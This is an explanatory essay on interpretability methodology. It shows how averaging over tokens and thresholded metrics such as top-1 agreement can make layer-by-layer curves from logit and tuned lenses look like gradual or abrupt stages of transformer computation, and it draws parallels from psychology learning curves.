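# How averaging and thresholds distort the apparent stages of transformer computation

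## How layer-by-layer curves are made and read as stages

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. It does this through a stack of layers, a dozen in small models and a hundred or more in some large ones. To study how the layers divide the work, researchers often measure something after each layer, average it over many tokens and prompts, and plot the average against layer number. They treat bends in the curve as borders between stages of computation. However, the average curve, including its bends, can differ from the curves of most individual tokens.

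For each position the network carries one vector, a list of several hundred to several thousand numbers. The vector starts as a table entry for the token, and every layer adds something to it. Write h_i(ℓ) for the vector at position i after layer ℓ. Then

h_i(ℓ) = h_i(ℓ−1) + u_i(ℓ),

where u_i(ℓ) is the layer's update. Part of the update comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier positions, and part from a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. The running sum is the residual stream. After the last layer, L, the network normalises the vector and multiplies it by an output matrix W_U, which yields one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

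p_i = softmax(W_U · Norm(h_i(L))).

This p_i is the model's next-token prediction at position i.

### Reading a prediction halfway through

All layers write into the same running sum, so the output matrix has the right dimensions for the vector at any depth. The logit lens, a technique from 2020, applies it early:

q_i(ℓ) = softmax(W_U · Norm(h_i(ℓ))).

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, point out that this amounts to setting the updates of all later layers to zero. The result is a next-token distribution for each layer, the last of which is the model's real output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the example of a twelve-layer model processing the sequence A B C A B. The token C might enter the top twenty candidates at layer 6 and rise to first by the final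 layer.

A middle layer can have the same dimensions as the final layer without storing information in the format that the output matrix decodes, and in some models the formats plainly differ. For BLOOM and OPT 125M, Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half of the layers, the top token under the logit lens was often the input token. They also averaged the lens's output over a dataset to measure how far it favours some vocabulary items over others, compared with the final layer. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the discrepancy was 4 to 5 bits in most layers. On the same measure, the outputs of two Pythia models differ by 0.0068 bits, although one model is some 75 times the size of the other.

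Their remedy is the tuned lens, which inserts a small trained correction for each layer:

q_i(ℓ) = softmax(W_U · Norm(A_ℓ h_i(ℓ) + b_ℓ)).

Training adjusts the matrix A_ℓ and the vector b_ℓ to bring q_i(ℓ) as close as possible, on average, to the model's final distribution, while the model stays frozen. The same correction applies to every token at that layer, so if a minority of tokens store their information in an unusual way, it will presumably work poorly for them.

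The same forward passes can produce a curve that climbs from the start or one that stays flat and then rises sharply, depending on the lens. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, compared the logit lens with a trained lens of this type on two 32-billion-parameter models. Under the trained lens, the token the model finally chose already ranked first at about 20% of positions after layer 1. Under the logit lens, it rarely ranked first until the last part of the network.

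Some of the early hits under a trained lens may come from guessing very common words, which will be right fairly often without any use of the context. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) applied tuned lenses to Pythia-6.9B. After the first layer, more than 75% of the top-ranked tokens were among the ten most frequent in English Wikipedia, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. Almost 80% of those first-layer choices had changed by the final layer.

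The decoded prediction may also play no part in what the model does next, which is why *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the logit lens as correlational. The tuned lens has somewhat better support, because when Belrose and colleagues removed the directions in the residual stream that most affected the lens, the model's own output tended to change a lot too.

### From one distribution to one number

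A distribution over tens of thousands of tokens does not fit on a plot, so researchers reduce it to a single number per layer. One common choice is the divergence from the final distribution, usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ_v p_i(v) · log₂ [ p_i(v) / q_i(ℓ)(v) ],

where the sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary. It is zero when the layer's distribution equals the final one. Entropy, −Σ_v q_i(ℓ)(v) · log₂ q_i(ℓ)(v), measures how widely the layer's distribution spreads its probability. It involves no comparison with the final output, so a confident prediction of the wrong token has low entropy as well. The rank of the final token is the place that the model's eventual top choice holds in the ordering at layer ℓ. Top-1 agreement is 1 if that token already holds first place and 0 if it does not.

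Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, and the model's final probabilities after "The cat sat on the" are 0.7 for "mat", 0.2 for "floor" and 0.1 for "roof". At layer 10 the lens gives them 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The divergence is then 0.54 bits, the entropy 1.30 bits, the rank of "mat" 2 and the agreement 0. At layer 11 the lens gives 0.44, 0.46 and 0.1. The divergence has fallen by more than half, to 0.23 bits, but the rank and agreement are unchanged. Divergence and entropy are continuous metrics, which move with every small change in the probabilities, while rank and agreement are threshold metrics, which move only when one token overtakes another. Threshold metrics can therefore make a slow change look sudden.

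### The averaged curve and the curves inside it

Whichever number researchers choose, call it m_i(ℓ). The index i stands for one example, meaning one token position in one prompt, measured at every layer. Plotting m_i(ℓ) against ℓ gives a single-example curve. The averaged curve is the mean of N such curves, taken layer by layer:

M(ℓ) = (1/N) Σ m_i(ℓ), with i running from 1 to N.

Papers differ widely in what i runs over. Studies of ordinary text often include every position in a large sample. In part of their work, Gupta and colleagues cut Wikipedia passages off at random points and followed the prediction of the next token. *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions and measures only the answer position, so i runs over questions. It reports the average rank of the answer options at each layer, along with the standard deviation to show how much the ranks vary between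 questions.

The meaning of M(ℓ) also depends on the metric. With top-1 agreement, every m_i(ℓ) is 0 or 1, so the average is the share of examples whose top prediction at layer ℓ matches the final output. The "decision flip rate" of Gupta and colleagues is one minus that share. A mean rank is easier to misread because a few extreme values can dominate it. If 999 examples have rank 1 and one has rank 20,001, the mean rank is 21.

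Descriptions of the forward pass can easily shift from the average over a sample, M(ℓ), to the individual input, m_i(ℓ). Belrose and colleagues write that a model's predictions tend to "converge smoothly" to the final distribution, with lower perplexity at each successive layer. Perplexity measures how badly a distribution predicts the actual next token. They computed it over 16.4 million tokens, so a smooth fall in perplexity describes the sample as a whole. They also print the layer-by-layer predictions for individual prompts, which are a different kind of evidence.

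In a single example, a step is a change that happens within about one layer, and a ramp is a change that takes many layers. The transition layer, written τ, or τ_i for example i, is the layer at which the change is centred. For a curve that moves from one level to another, the natural choice for τ is the layer where the curve is halfway between them.

The settling layer, which some papers call the saturation layer, is the earliest layer from which the top-ranked token stays the same to the end. It can come after the layer where that token first ranks top, since the token can drop from first place and later return. Gupta and colleagues recorded the first time a token's rank crossed a given threshold, then repeated the analysis with the last time and got qualitatively similar results. Every example has a settling layer, at the latest the final one, whether its prediction changed abruptly or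 gradually. If "mat" permanently replaces "floor" as the top token at layer 12, the settling layer is 12 even if the probability of "mat" keeps rising slowly for another ten layers.

### The four-stage proposal

*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gives a widely cited reading of averaged curves as stages. It covers 16 models from five families: GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. The models are small by present standards, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters and 12 to 48 layers. The text was one million tokens from random sequences of the Pile, a large public corpus.

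They first deleted a single layer, so that the residual stream skipped it, and in a separate experiment swapped two neighbouring layers. They then compared the output with that of the intact model. Without retraining, the models retained 72–95% of their original top-1 accuracy. Most of the harm came from changes at the ends of the network. Changing the first layer severely impaired every model and made its predictions very uncertain. Changing the middle layers did little harm, and swapping them did less than deleting them.

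The results of these experiments are also plotted against depth, but ℓ has a different meaning. With the lenses, ℓ is the depth the computation has reached. In a deletion curve, ℓ is the layer removed, and m_i(ℓ) is the resulting change in the final output at position i. A bend in this curve means that neighbouring layers differ in how much the output depends on them. It does not show that a prediction changes at that depth.

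Lad and colleagues combined the damage curves with measurements on intact models and proposed four stages. In the first, detokenization, early layers join neighbouring tokens into words and names. The evidence is the fragility of the first layers and the pattern of attention weights. Averaged over a layer's attention heads and over positions, early attention goes mainly to the nearest few tokens, and later attention spreads out. In the second stage, feature engineering, layers build up features of meaning. To study this stage, the researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take one layer's vectors as input, to judge whether a word such as "bank" has the same sense in two sentences. Probe accuracy peaks near the middle of the network, at only about 60% on a yes-or-no question. Entropy under the logit lens is still high at that depth.

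Prediction ensembling begins around the network's midpoint, where mean entropy and mean divergence from the final distribution start to decline steadily. Prediction neurons, feed-forward units whose output weights strongly raise the logits of particular tokens, become common in the same region. In the last layers, suppression neurons, which lower the logits of particular tokens, outnumber prediction neurons, and the feed-forward updates grow larger. Lad and colleagues named this stage residual sharpening. To test the idea, they ran blocks of five layers twice. Repeating blocks from the later half of the network lowered the entropy of the final output.

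One part of this evidence, the number of prediction neurons in each layer, does not depend on averaging over tokens, because the researchers classify neurons from the weights alone, by the shape of each neuron's effect on the logits. The count shows which layers contain these neurons, but it cannot show at which layer a particular prediction changes, because a layer with many prediction neurons may matter a great deal at one position and hardly at all at another.

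The border between feature engineering and prediction ensembling depends more on the logit lens. According to Lad and colleagues, the network makes little progress towards the next token during feature engineering. (In one sentence they call the divergence "low" in the early and middle layers, which looks like a slip, since they later describe it as falling from the middle onwards.) But Lombardo and colleagues, using a trained lens, found that the share of positions where the final token ranks first rose from 20% to 35% within roughly the first fifth of the network. The two groups used mostly different models, so their results do not directly conflict, but the logit lens may well account for part of the flat stretch before the midpoint.

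Lad and colleagues call the stage boundaries approximate and allow that several stages may occur within one layer. They also write that the framework describes aggregate trends and that individual tokens may follow their own paths. The newest version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2025), appeared in the proceedings of NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. In its abstract, they rename the last stage "residual calibration" and offer a "hypothesis" for interpreting depth instead of the earlier abstract's "framework". The 72–95% figure and the other three stages are unchanged.

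Later papers sometimes omit the caution. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) cites the proposal to support the statement that layers have distinct behaviours that "change sharply in depth". *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) summarises it as identifying "four distinct phases".

Researchers also disagree on the number of stages. Lombardo and colleagues divide the network into three, covering on average 20%, 59% and 21% of its depth. They smooth a curve of how similar the lens corrections of adjacent layers are, then look for one breakpoint in each half. They had good reason to expect a rise, a plateau and a descent, because simple single-peaked curves fitted the data well, but this procedure returns three phases from any curve. Their measure of how often the final token ranks first changes continuously across all three.

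Gupta and colleagues report two phases on multiple-choice questions, with a "phase transition" between them. In the first half of the network the valid options rise to the top ranks, and in the second half the model settles on one of them. They supported this with an intervention, replacing the vector at a chosen layer of a multiple-choice run with one from a sentiment task. The model still answered with a letter from A to D when the replacement was early, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it was late. This evidence is causal and does not depend on a lens. But the plot shows the percentage of questions with each kind of answer, so the slope of the curve still reflects both how the answer to a single question changes across layers and how questions differ from one another.

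The same ambiguity affects the steady decline that Lad and colleagues found from mid-depth onwards. They take it to suggest that the model is "gradually committing to a particular output". Each position may commit gradually, or each may commit within a layer or so, some early and some late, so that only their average is gradual. We can't tell from the averaged curve whether single examples change in steps or in ramps, or whether they change at the same layer or at layers scattered over much of the network.

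## How averaging makes sharp changes look gradual

Suppose that every example changes in a step. Its measurement m_i(ℓ) is 0 before the transition layer τ_i and 1 from that layer on. At any given layer, an example adds a 1 to the total if its transition has already happened and a 0 if it has not. So

M(ℓ) = (number of examples with τ_i ≤ ℓ) / N.

The averaged curve is a running count of the examples that have changed so far. Its rise from one layer to the next is

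M(ℓ) − M(ℓ−1) = share of examples with τ_i = ℓ.

If the transitions are spread over twenty layers, the average takes twenty layers to rise, even though each example changes within one. The slope of the average therefore depends on how widely the transitions are spread, not on how quickly each example changes.

Psychologists encountered this problem long before transformers existed, in averages over learners and practice trials rather than tokens and layers. In *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, Smith and Ell (2015) simulated 50 learners whose accuracy jumps from about 50% to nearly 100% between one block of six trials and the next, as if each had suddenly discovered a rule. The jump occurs at block 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 32 blocks, and the group's mean accuracy rises gradually over the 100 blocks. With this spread, the formula above gives an average gain of about 0.6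 percentage points per block where the curve is steepest, while each learner gains about 50 points in a single block.

### When the changes have a shape of their own

Single-example curves need not be steps. Suppose instead that all examples follow the same course g, only at different depths:

m_i(ℓ) = g(ℓ − τ_i).

Write P(t) for the share of examples whose transition layer is t. Grouping the examples by transition layer gives

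M(ℓ) = Σ_t P(t) · g(ℓ − t).

This is a convolution, which spreads g over the distribution of transition layers. The average is the sum of copies of g, one placed at each layer t and scaled by P(t). If all examples change at the same layer, there is only one copy, so the average has exactly the shape of g. If g is a step, the formula reduces to the running count.

*Combining Information from Multiple Participants*, a textbook chapter on fitting psychological models, simulates 100 subjects who each perform at chance for a while and then improve along a straight line. The rate of improvement varies only slightly between subjects, but the starting point varies a lot, with a standard deviation of 20 trials in a task of 120. In the average, learning seems to begin at once and follow a smooth curve, although no subject learns that way. The simulated results closely match those of an experiment with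 rats that Hayes published in 1953. The Psychonomic Society's *On being SMARTer than Vincent* uses a similar case to illustrate where simple averaging is "clearly a wrong strategy". In its example, five people differ in ability, but their error rates rise equally fast as problems get harder.

The smearing follows a simple rule based on the centre and width of a rise. If a curve rises from 0 to 1 without falling back, its increases from layer to layer are non-negative and add up to one, so they can be treated as probabilities over the layers. The mean of this distribution is the centre of the rise, and its standard deviation is the width. A step has width zero. For a symmetrical rise, the centre is within half a layer of the halfway point, so it can serve as τ here.

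Now draw an example at random, and then draw a layer with probability equal to that example's increase there. The result is the example's τ plus an offset that depends on the shape of its curve. Over many draws, the layers follow the increases of the averaged curve. Variances of independent quantities add, so if shape and timing are independent,

W² = T² + w²,

where W is the width of the averaged curve, T is the timing spread (the standard deviation of τ) and w is the width of the change in a single example.

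Measuring W gives one equation with two unknowns, the timing spread and the width of each example's change. A W of 5 layers could come from steps with a timing spread of 5, identical ramps of width 5 with no timing spread, or ramps of width 3 with a timing spread of 4. Because both unknowns are squared in the equation, the smaller one tends to have little effect on W. With a timing spread of 5 layers, doubling the width of every example's change from 1 layer to 2 only increases W from 5.1 layers to 5.4.

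### Two populations with the same average

Suppose a model has 32 layers, and we measure a value for each token in two populations of 800 tokens. In population A, each token's value jumps from 0 to 1 at a single layer, with 100 tokens jumping at each layer from 13 to 20. In population B, every token's value rises by 1/8 per layer over the same eight layers.

| Layer | Tokens of A at 0 | Tokens of A at 1 | Mean of A | Every token of B | Mean of B |
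| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–12 | 800 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 700 | 100 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 14 | 600 | 200 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 15 | 500 | 300 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 16 | 400 | 400 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 17 | 300 | 500 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 18 | 200 | 600 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 19 | 100 | 700 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| 20–32 | 0 | 800 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two averages are identical at every layer, even though at layer 16 the tokens of A are at 0 or 1 and those of B are all at 0.5. A larger sample, such as the million tokens Lad and colleagues used for their four-stage proposal, would make the plotted line more precise, but the line would still be the same for both populations.

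Mixtures of the two give the same average as well. Each token could ramp over two layers, with a quarter of the tokens starting at each of layers 13, 15, 17 and 19, or over four layers, with half starting at 13 and half at 17. In both cases the average again rises by 1/8 per layer. The squared width of the average is 5.25 in all four cases. It comes entirely from timing spread in A and entirely from the ramp in B. With two-layer ramps, timing spread contributes 5 and the ramp 0.25. With four-layer ramps, the contributions are 4 and 1.25.

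In A, layer 16 makes the whole change for one token in eight and does nothing to the rest, while in B it makes an eighth of the change for every token. Someone looking for the mechanism could study any token in B, but in A would have to find the tokens that layer 16 changes. Deleting the layer would not necessarily distinguish the two populations. If no later layer makes up for the loss, the deletion lowers the average final score by 1/8 in both, so a plot of average damage against depth would have the same ambiguity.

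Population B is impossible with top-1 agreement because a single example can only score 0 or 1. Lombardo and colleagues found that the share of positions where the final token ranks first rises gradually. That rise must therefore come from tokens that switch at different layers, but it doesn't show how fast the underlying probabilities changed.

### What a sharp average implies

Much more follows when the average itself is sharp. Take a metric that lies between 0 and 1, and suppose that its mean jumps by J from one layer to the next. Let s be the share of examples that jump by at least h at that layer, where h is some number below 1. None of these examples can rise by more than 1, because that is the length of the whole scale. Each of the others rises by less than h, or falls. So the mean jump satisfies

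J ≤ s · 1 + (1 − s) · h,

and solving for s gives

s ≥ (J − h) / (1 − h).

If the mean jumps by 0.8 in one layer and h is 0.5, then s is at least 0.3/0.5, so at least 60% of the examples must have crossed half the scale or more in that layer. This bound can't be improved, because if 60% of the examples jump by the full 1 and the rest by just under 0.5, the mean jump is just under 0.8. For the same J of 0.8, at least 75% of the examples must jump by 0.2 or more, and at least a third by 0.7 or more. When h is as large as J, the bound falls to zero.

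In populations A and B the mean never rises by more than 0.125 per layer, so we can't use the bound to tell whether any example makes a large jump. If no example falls back, at most J/h of the examples can jump by h or more at a given layer, since otherwise they alone would lift the mean by more than J. With J at 0.125, at most a quarter of the examples can jump by half the scale or more at the same layer. But every example may still make such a jump at some layer, as in A.

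A gradual average can come from individual examples that change abruptly or gradually, but a sharp average requires the plotted metric to change in many examples together. If that metric uses a threshold, the underlying quantity may still have changed slowly.

The same argument applies to a rise over several layers. If the mean climbs by 0.8 over three layers, at least 60% of the examples must have climbed by half the scale or more. But the argument requires a metric with known limits, which some common metrics lack. If the one extreme token in the earlier mean-rank example reaches rank 1 in a single layer, the mean falls from 21 to 1 while the other 999 tokens stay where they were. The KL divergence has no upper limit either, so a few extreme tokens can produce a sharp drop in its mean.

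Entropy can be at most log₂ of the vocabulary size, or about 15.6 bits for 50,000 tokens. Dividing by this maximum puts entropy on a scale from 0 to 1, but the resulting guarantee is weak. If mean entropy falls by 3 bits in one layer, which would look dramatic on most plots, J is only 0.19. This guarantees that entropy fell by 1.6 bits or more in at least about a tenth of the examples.

### Reversals, cancellation and mixed shapes

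The running count treats each example as changing once and staying changed, but some tokens do not. *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* (2026) examines how the vector at each position goes from representing the current token to representing the next one. It uses the logit lens to count how often each layer's vectors decode to the current token and how often to the next. In Gemma-2-2B, the transition comes at around layer 17 when averaged over 1,000 sequences of Wikipedia text. The paper also prints the decoded tokens for one sequence. At one position, the lens gives "musical" at every layer from 0 to 6, but two positions later it alternates over the same layers between "into" and the start-of-text marker.

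A position that alternates has no single transition layer. When examples can switch back, the running count becomes a balance:

M(ℓ) − M(ℓ−1) = share switching from 0 to 1 − share switching from 1 to 0.

A rise of ten percentage points may mean that 10% of the examples switched on, or that 40% switched on and 30% switched off. Plotting the share of examples that have passed their settling layer avoids this ambiguity. That share cannot fall, and for top-1 agreement it cannot exceed the averaged curve. The gap between the two is the share of examples whose top token matches the final one at that layer but changes again later. The lower bound for sharp averages needs no correction, because it concerns one change between two layers and already allows for examples whose values fall.

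Changes in opposite directions can also cancel. Suppose that at layer 20 entropy drops by 4 bits for half the tokens and rises by 4 bits for the other half. Every token has changed abruptly, but the mean is flat. A flat stretch in an averaged curve is therefore weak evidence that nothing is happening there. This applies to the early and middle layers, where Lad and colleagues saw little progress towards the next token. If some tokens were approaching their final distribution while others moved away from it, the mean divergence could stay level. We can't tell from the mean whether this happens.

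The smearing formula also assumes that shape and timing are unrelated. This could easily be false in a transformer, where easy tokens might change early and in one step while hard ones take many layers. If half the tokens step at layer 10 and the other half ramp up evenly over layers 11 to 20, the average jumps to 0.5 at layer 10 and then gains 0.05 per layer. No single g, smeared over the true transition layers, gives this curve.

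The squared widths still add up in this case, as long as τ is the centre of each rise and w² is the mean of the squared widths. The squared width is 8.25 for the ramps and zero for the steps, so the mean is about 4.1. Adding the variance of the centres, about 7.6, gives 11.7, which equals the squared width of the average. But the square root of 4.1 is about 2 layers, which matches neither the ramps, at about 2.9 layers, nor the steps, at zero. If τ is instead the halfway point and the rises are lopsided, the addition can fail, because the late tokens may have longer tails than the early ones and the two variances are then no longer independent.

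### Estes and the group learning curve

The point has a long history in the study of learning. According to *Slow or sudden*, a review of learning curves in neuroscience, early researchers disagreed over whether animals learn by trial and error or by testing hypotheses. Krechevsky, one of those researchers, insisted in the 1930s that valid information about behaviour comes "only by studying the actual individual as an individual". Erdfelder, Quevedo Pütter and Schnuerch (2024), in *On aggregation invariance of multinomial processing tree models*, trace the mathematical debate to four 1950s papers by Sidman, Hayes, Bakan and Estes.

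The debate mattered because the rival theories made opposite claims about individual learners. One held that each trial strengthens a habit a little, the other that the learner knows nothing until a moment of insight and everything after it. Smith and Little (2018) point out in *Small is beautiful* that averaging learners of the second kind produces the smooth curve that the first theory predicts.

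The psychologist William Estes published a paper in 1956 on what group curves can tell us about individuals. According to Smith and Ell, he warned that a mean curve could come from an infinite variety of individual curves, and concluded that averaged data generally can't reveal the form of individual learning. Populations A and B and the two mixtures are four examples of different individual curves that produce the same mean curve.

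Estes did not conclude that group curves were useless. If a theory states the function that each individual follows, one can work out what the average of such functions must look like and compare it with the data. Some functions keep their form. Suppose each learner follows a quadratic curve with personal values of a, b and c:

y_i = a_i + b_i x + c_i x².

If each learner follows a quadratic a + bx + cx², the mean over learners is ā + b̄x + c̄x², which is also a quadratic. The function y = a log x keeps its form under averaging too. *Combining Information from Multiple Participants* quotes Estes's rule of thumb that a function keeps its form if each parameter either stands alone or multiplies something that depends only on x. The exponential a + b·e^(−cx) breaks this rule because c is in the exponent, and g(ℓ − τ) breaks it because τ is inside g. Averaging therefore changes the shape of both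 steps and ramps when their timing varies.

The exponential shows how much the form can change. Suppose that errors fall as e^(−cx), where x is the amount of practice, and that the rates c vary between learners according to an exponential distribution with mean 1. Then the average is

∫ e^(−cx) · e^(−c) dc = 1 / (1 + x), with c running from 0 to infinity.

At x = 9, a learner with the mean rate has about 0.0001 of the original errors left, but the group average is still 0.1, because most of the remaining errors belong to the slowest learners. Each learner's remaining errors fall by a constant proportion with every unit of practice, while the group average falls by a shrinking proportion. In *How averaging individual curves transforms their shape* (2023), which covers several distributions of learning rates, averaging exponentials tends to produce a power function, such as 1/(1 + x), and averaging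 power functions tends to produce a "log power function".

Averaging seems to have misled psychologists, who long held that skill improves with practice according to a power law. In 2000, Heathcote and colleagues fitted curves to individual rather than averaged data, found that exponentials fit better, and attributed the power law's earlier success to averaging.

Estes's approach can also be used to rule out theories about layer-by-layer curves. If every token stepped at layer 16, the average would step there too, and the average in the table does not. If every token moved in a straight line from the first layer to the last, the average would also be straight, so a curve that stays flat until mid-depth and then declines rules that out. An average that fits a theory proves much less. The average of straight lines is always straight, but the average of population A is also straight from layer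 12 to layer 20, even though no token in A follows a straight line.

Real learners vary in how abruptly they improve. Smith and Ell took two experiments in which people learned to sort images by a rule, and aligned the participants' records at the block where each person mastered the task. Accuracy rose by about 40 percentage points between the block before and that one. Glautier (2013), in *Revisiting the learning curve (once again)*, found more variety among people learning to predict outcomes. Some found the solution almost at once, others improved slowly, and many gave answers that fluctuated from trial to trial even after they seemed to have learned. So showing that a group curve is an artefact of averaging doesn't establish that the individuals changed in steps.

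Averaging is sometimes harmless, or even better than analysing each person separately. The time people take to check whether an item is in a memorised list grows roughly linearly with the list's length, and Erdfelder and colleagues use this as an example of a group average that keeps the right form. Smith and Little report that, for models of fast decisions, fits to suitably averaged data usually agree well with the average of fits to individuals. They also cite simulations in which group data gave better parameter estimates when each person had completed only a few trials. They advise judging case by case.

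Much of the benefit in those cases comes from smoothing out noise. A person's accuracy on six trials is a poor estimate of what that person knows, so psychologists often need to pool data to see any pattern. Layer measurements rarely have this problem, because running the same prompt through the same model again gives the same curve, apart from rounding and any deliberate randomness. The lens may be biased, but averaging over tokens does not remove a bias that they share. Researchers can therefore usually plot the single-example curves, which they have already computed to take the average.

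## How thresholds make gradual changes look abrupt

With a threshold metric, many slowly changing examples can appear to jump together, simply because they pass the cut-off at about the same depth.

Take one token position in a model with 32 layers. Two candidates compete for first place, the eventual winner and its closest rival, and all other tokens have negligible probability. Let d(ℓ) be the logit gap after layer ℓ, meaning the winner's logit minus the rival's. It starts at −4, and every layer adds 0.25:

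d(ℓ) = −4 + 0.25ℓ.

With two candidates, the softmax gives the winner the probability

p(ℓ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d(ℓ))),

and top-1 agreement is 1 if d(ℓ) is above zero and 0 otherwise.

| Layer | Logit gap | Probability of the winner | Top-1 agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −4 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 8 | −2 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 12 | −1 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 15 | −0.25 | 0.44 | 0 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 17 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 1 |
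| 20 | 1 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 24 | 2 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 32 | 4 | 0.98 | 1 |

Each layer adds a quarter of a logit to the gap, so the gap takes about 26 layers to cover the middle 80% of its range. The probability takes about 18 layers to rise from 10%, at a gap of −2.2, to 90%, at a gap of +2.2. Agreement flips in a single layer. Layer 1 raises the probability by half a percentage point and layer 17 raises it by six, because the softmax is steepest where the candidates' logits are equal.

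The flip stays just as abrupt when the underlying change is more gradual. With 320 layers that each add 0.025, agreement still changes within one layer. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proves this in general. If a score starts below a cut-off and ends above it, the thresholded metric must jump where the score crosses, however small the increments. The paper describes the jump as "evidence about the metric and the crossing point".

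### When many tokens cross together

Now let the tokens differ. Each still gains 0.25 logits per layer, but the starting gaps follow a normal distribution around −4 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A token that starts at a crosses zero at

τ = −a / 0.25,

so half a logit of difference at the start becomes two layers of difference in the crossing. The averaged agreement climbs from 10% to 90% in about 5 layers, although no token jumped. The mean probability of the same tokens still takes about 18.

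Under top-1 agreement every example has width zero, so the whole width of the averaged curve is timing spread. If s is the spread of starting gaps in logits and r is the gain per layer, then

T = s / r.

Averaged agreement goes from 10% to 90% in about one layer when s is 0.1 logits, and in about 20 layers when s is 2 logits. The tokens move at the same speed in both cases, so the steepness of a thresholded average measures how alike the examples are, relative to the speed at which they move. Differences in speed have a similar effect. If all tokens start at −4 logits but their gains per layer vary with a standard deviation of 0.03 logits, they cross the threshold about two layers apart.

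Toxicologists routinely read such curves this way. An insect either survives a dose or dies, and the share that die rises with the dose. *Physiological correlates of ecological divergence along an urbanization gradient* compared two forms of a malaria mosquito exposed to ammonia and found a steeper mortality curve in one of them. It concludes that ammonia tolerance varies less within that form. The steeper curve does not mean that individual mosquitoes of that form die more suddenly.

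A threshold can even be the right tool for measuring spread. *Characterizing heterogeneous single-cell dose responses computationally and experimentally using threshold inhibition surfaces* simulates four cell populations whose averaged responses to a drug are practically indistinguishable. Plotting the share of cells whose activity falls below a cut-off, such as 60% of normal, makes the populations easy to tell apart.

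The same formula appears in work on model size. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) expresses a pass-or-fail benchmark score as the probability that a continuous score exceeds a cut-off, so exact-match scoring can make an ability seem to appear suddenly as models grow.

### Every token has a settling layer

Every token has a settling layer by definition, even if its prediction only drifts, so this layer does not necessarily mark a sudden change in the prediction. In the worked example it is layer 17, where the winner leads with 56% before gaining steadily over another 15 layers.

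Even a useless lens would produce settling layers. If it picked one of two tokens by coin toss at every layer, half of all positions would settle at the last layer, a quarter at the one before, and so on. In *Looking Beyond The Top-1*, Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024) also found settling events in a network with random weights.

Their own definition is slightly stricter because the event has to happen before the last layer. A token fails this test only if the last two layers disagree on the top token. They analyzed only tokens that settled within the first 85% of the network, to leave enough later layers to study. They compare the event to a switch that flips on and stays on. A gradual rise that brings the token to the top at the same depth would also meet the definition, so the evidence for a switch has to come from their other experiments, which probe and alter the model's internal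 vectors.

Measuring an event that may never happen is more informative. *Darkness Visible* (2026) measures when the correct next token, rather than the model's own final choice, first ranks top. Under the tuned lens, the correct token never ranked top at any layer for 53% of 204,800 tokens in a 12-layer model. It did for the other 47%, but the model's final accuracy was only 39%, so for about 8% of tokens the correct answer must have ranked top at some layer and then dropped. Settling layers can't reveal these cases because they are defined by agreement with the model's final choice, whether or not that choice is correct.

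The depth at which tokens settle can still be a real finding. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (Hu, 2026) reports that tokens settle late in most of six open models. This result describes where the winning token overtakes its last competing token, not how quickly it does so. It also relies on the logit lens, which tends to show the model's final prediction emerging at a later layer than a trained lens does.

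### Deep-thinking tokens

A cut-off on a continuous metric creates the same problem as top-1 agreement, with the added difficulty that someone has to choose the cut-off. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, use two of them to measure how much effort a model puts into each token it writes. They decode every layer with the logit lens and compute its Jensen–Shannon divergence from the final distribution p:

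D(ℓ) = H((p + q(ℓ))/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q(ℓ)),

where H is entropy and q(ℓ) is the distribution at layer ℓ. Measured in bits, it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The settling depth is the first layer at which the running minimum of D, its lowest value so far, is 0.5 or less. A token counts as "deep-thinking" if its settling depth lies at or beyond 85% of the network. In a model with 36 layers, that means layer 31 or later.

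They introduce the running minimum to enforce "a strict notion of settling", but it has no effect because it first reaches 0.5 at the same layer as D. If a token's divergence dips to 0.45 at layer 5, then returns to 0.9 and stays there until layer 35, the token still counts as settled at layer 5. Yauw, Kou and Yang (2026), in *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning*, use the same measure and the same two cut-offs but require the divergence to stay below 0.5 through the final layer. This rule can make a token's settling depth later but never earlier, so it classifies at least as many tokens as deep. They say the measure "fires on too many tokens" to be a useful signal by itself.

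In the worked example, the settling depth depends heavily on the cut-off. The token's divergence from its final distribution falls smoothly from 0.87, and with a cut-off of 0.5 its settling depth is layer 12. It would be layer 6 with a cut-off of 0.75 and layer 17 with 0.25. At layer 12 the token counts as settled, although its final top prediction has a probability of only 27% and still ranks below a rival.

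Chen and colleagues' main result is a correlation between accuracy and the share of deep-thinking tokens in a response. They sampled 25 responses to each question, sorted them into five bins by this share, and compared the bins' mean accuracy. Over 32 combinations of model and benchmark, the correlation averaged 0.687 and was positive in 30. Each correlation is calculated from only five averages, so it can be high even if the share predicts little about whether a single response is correct.

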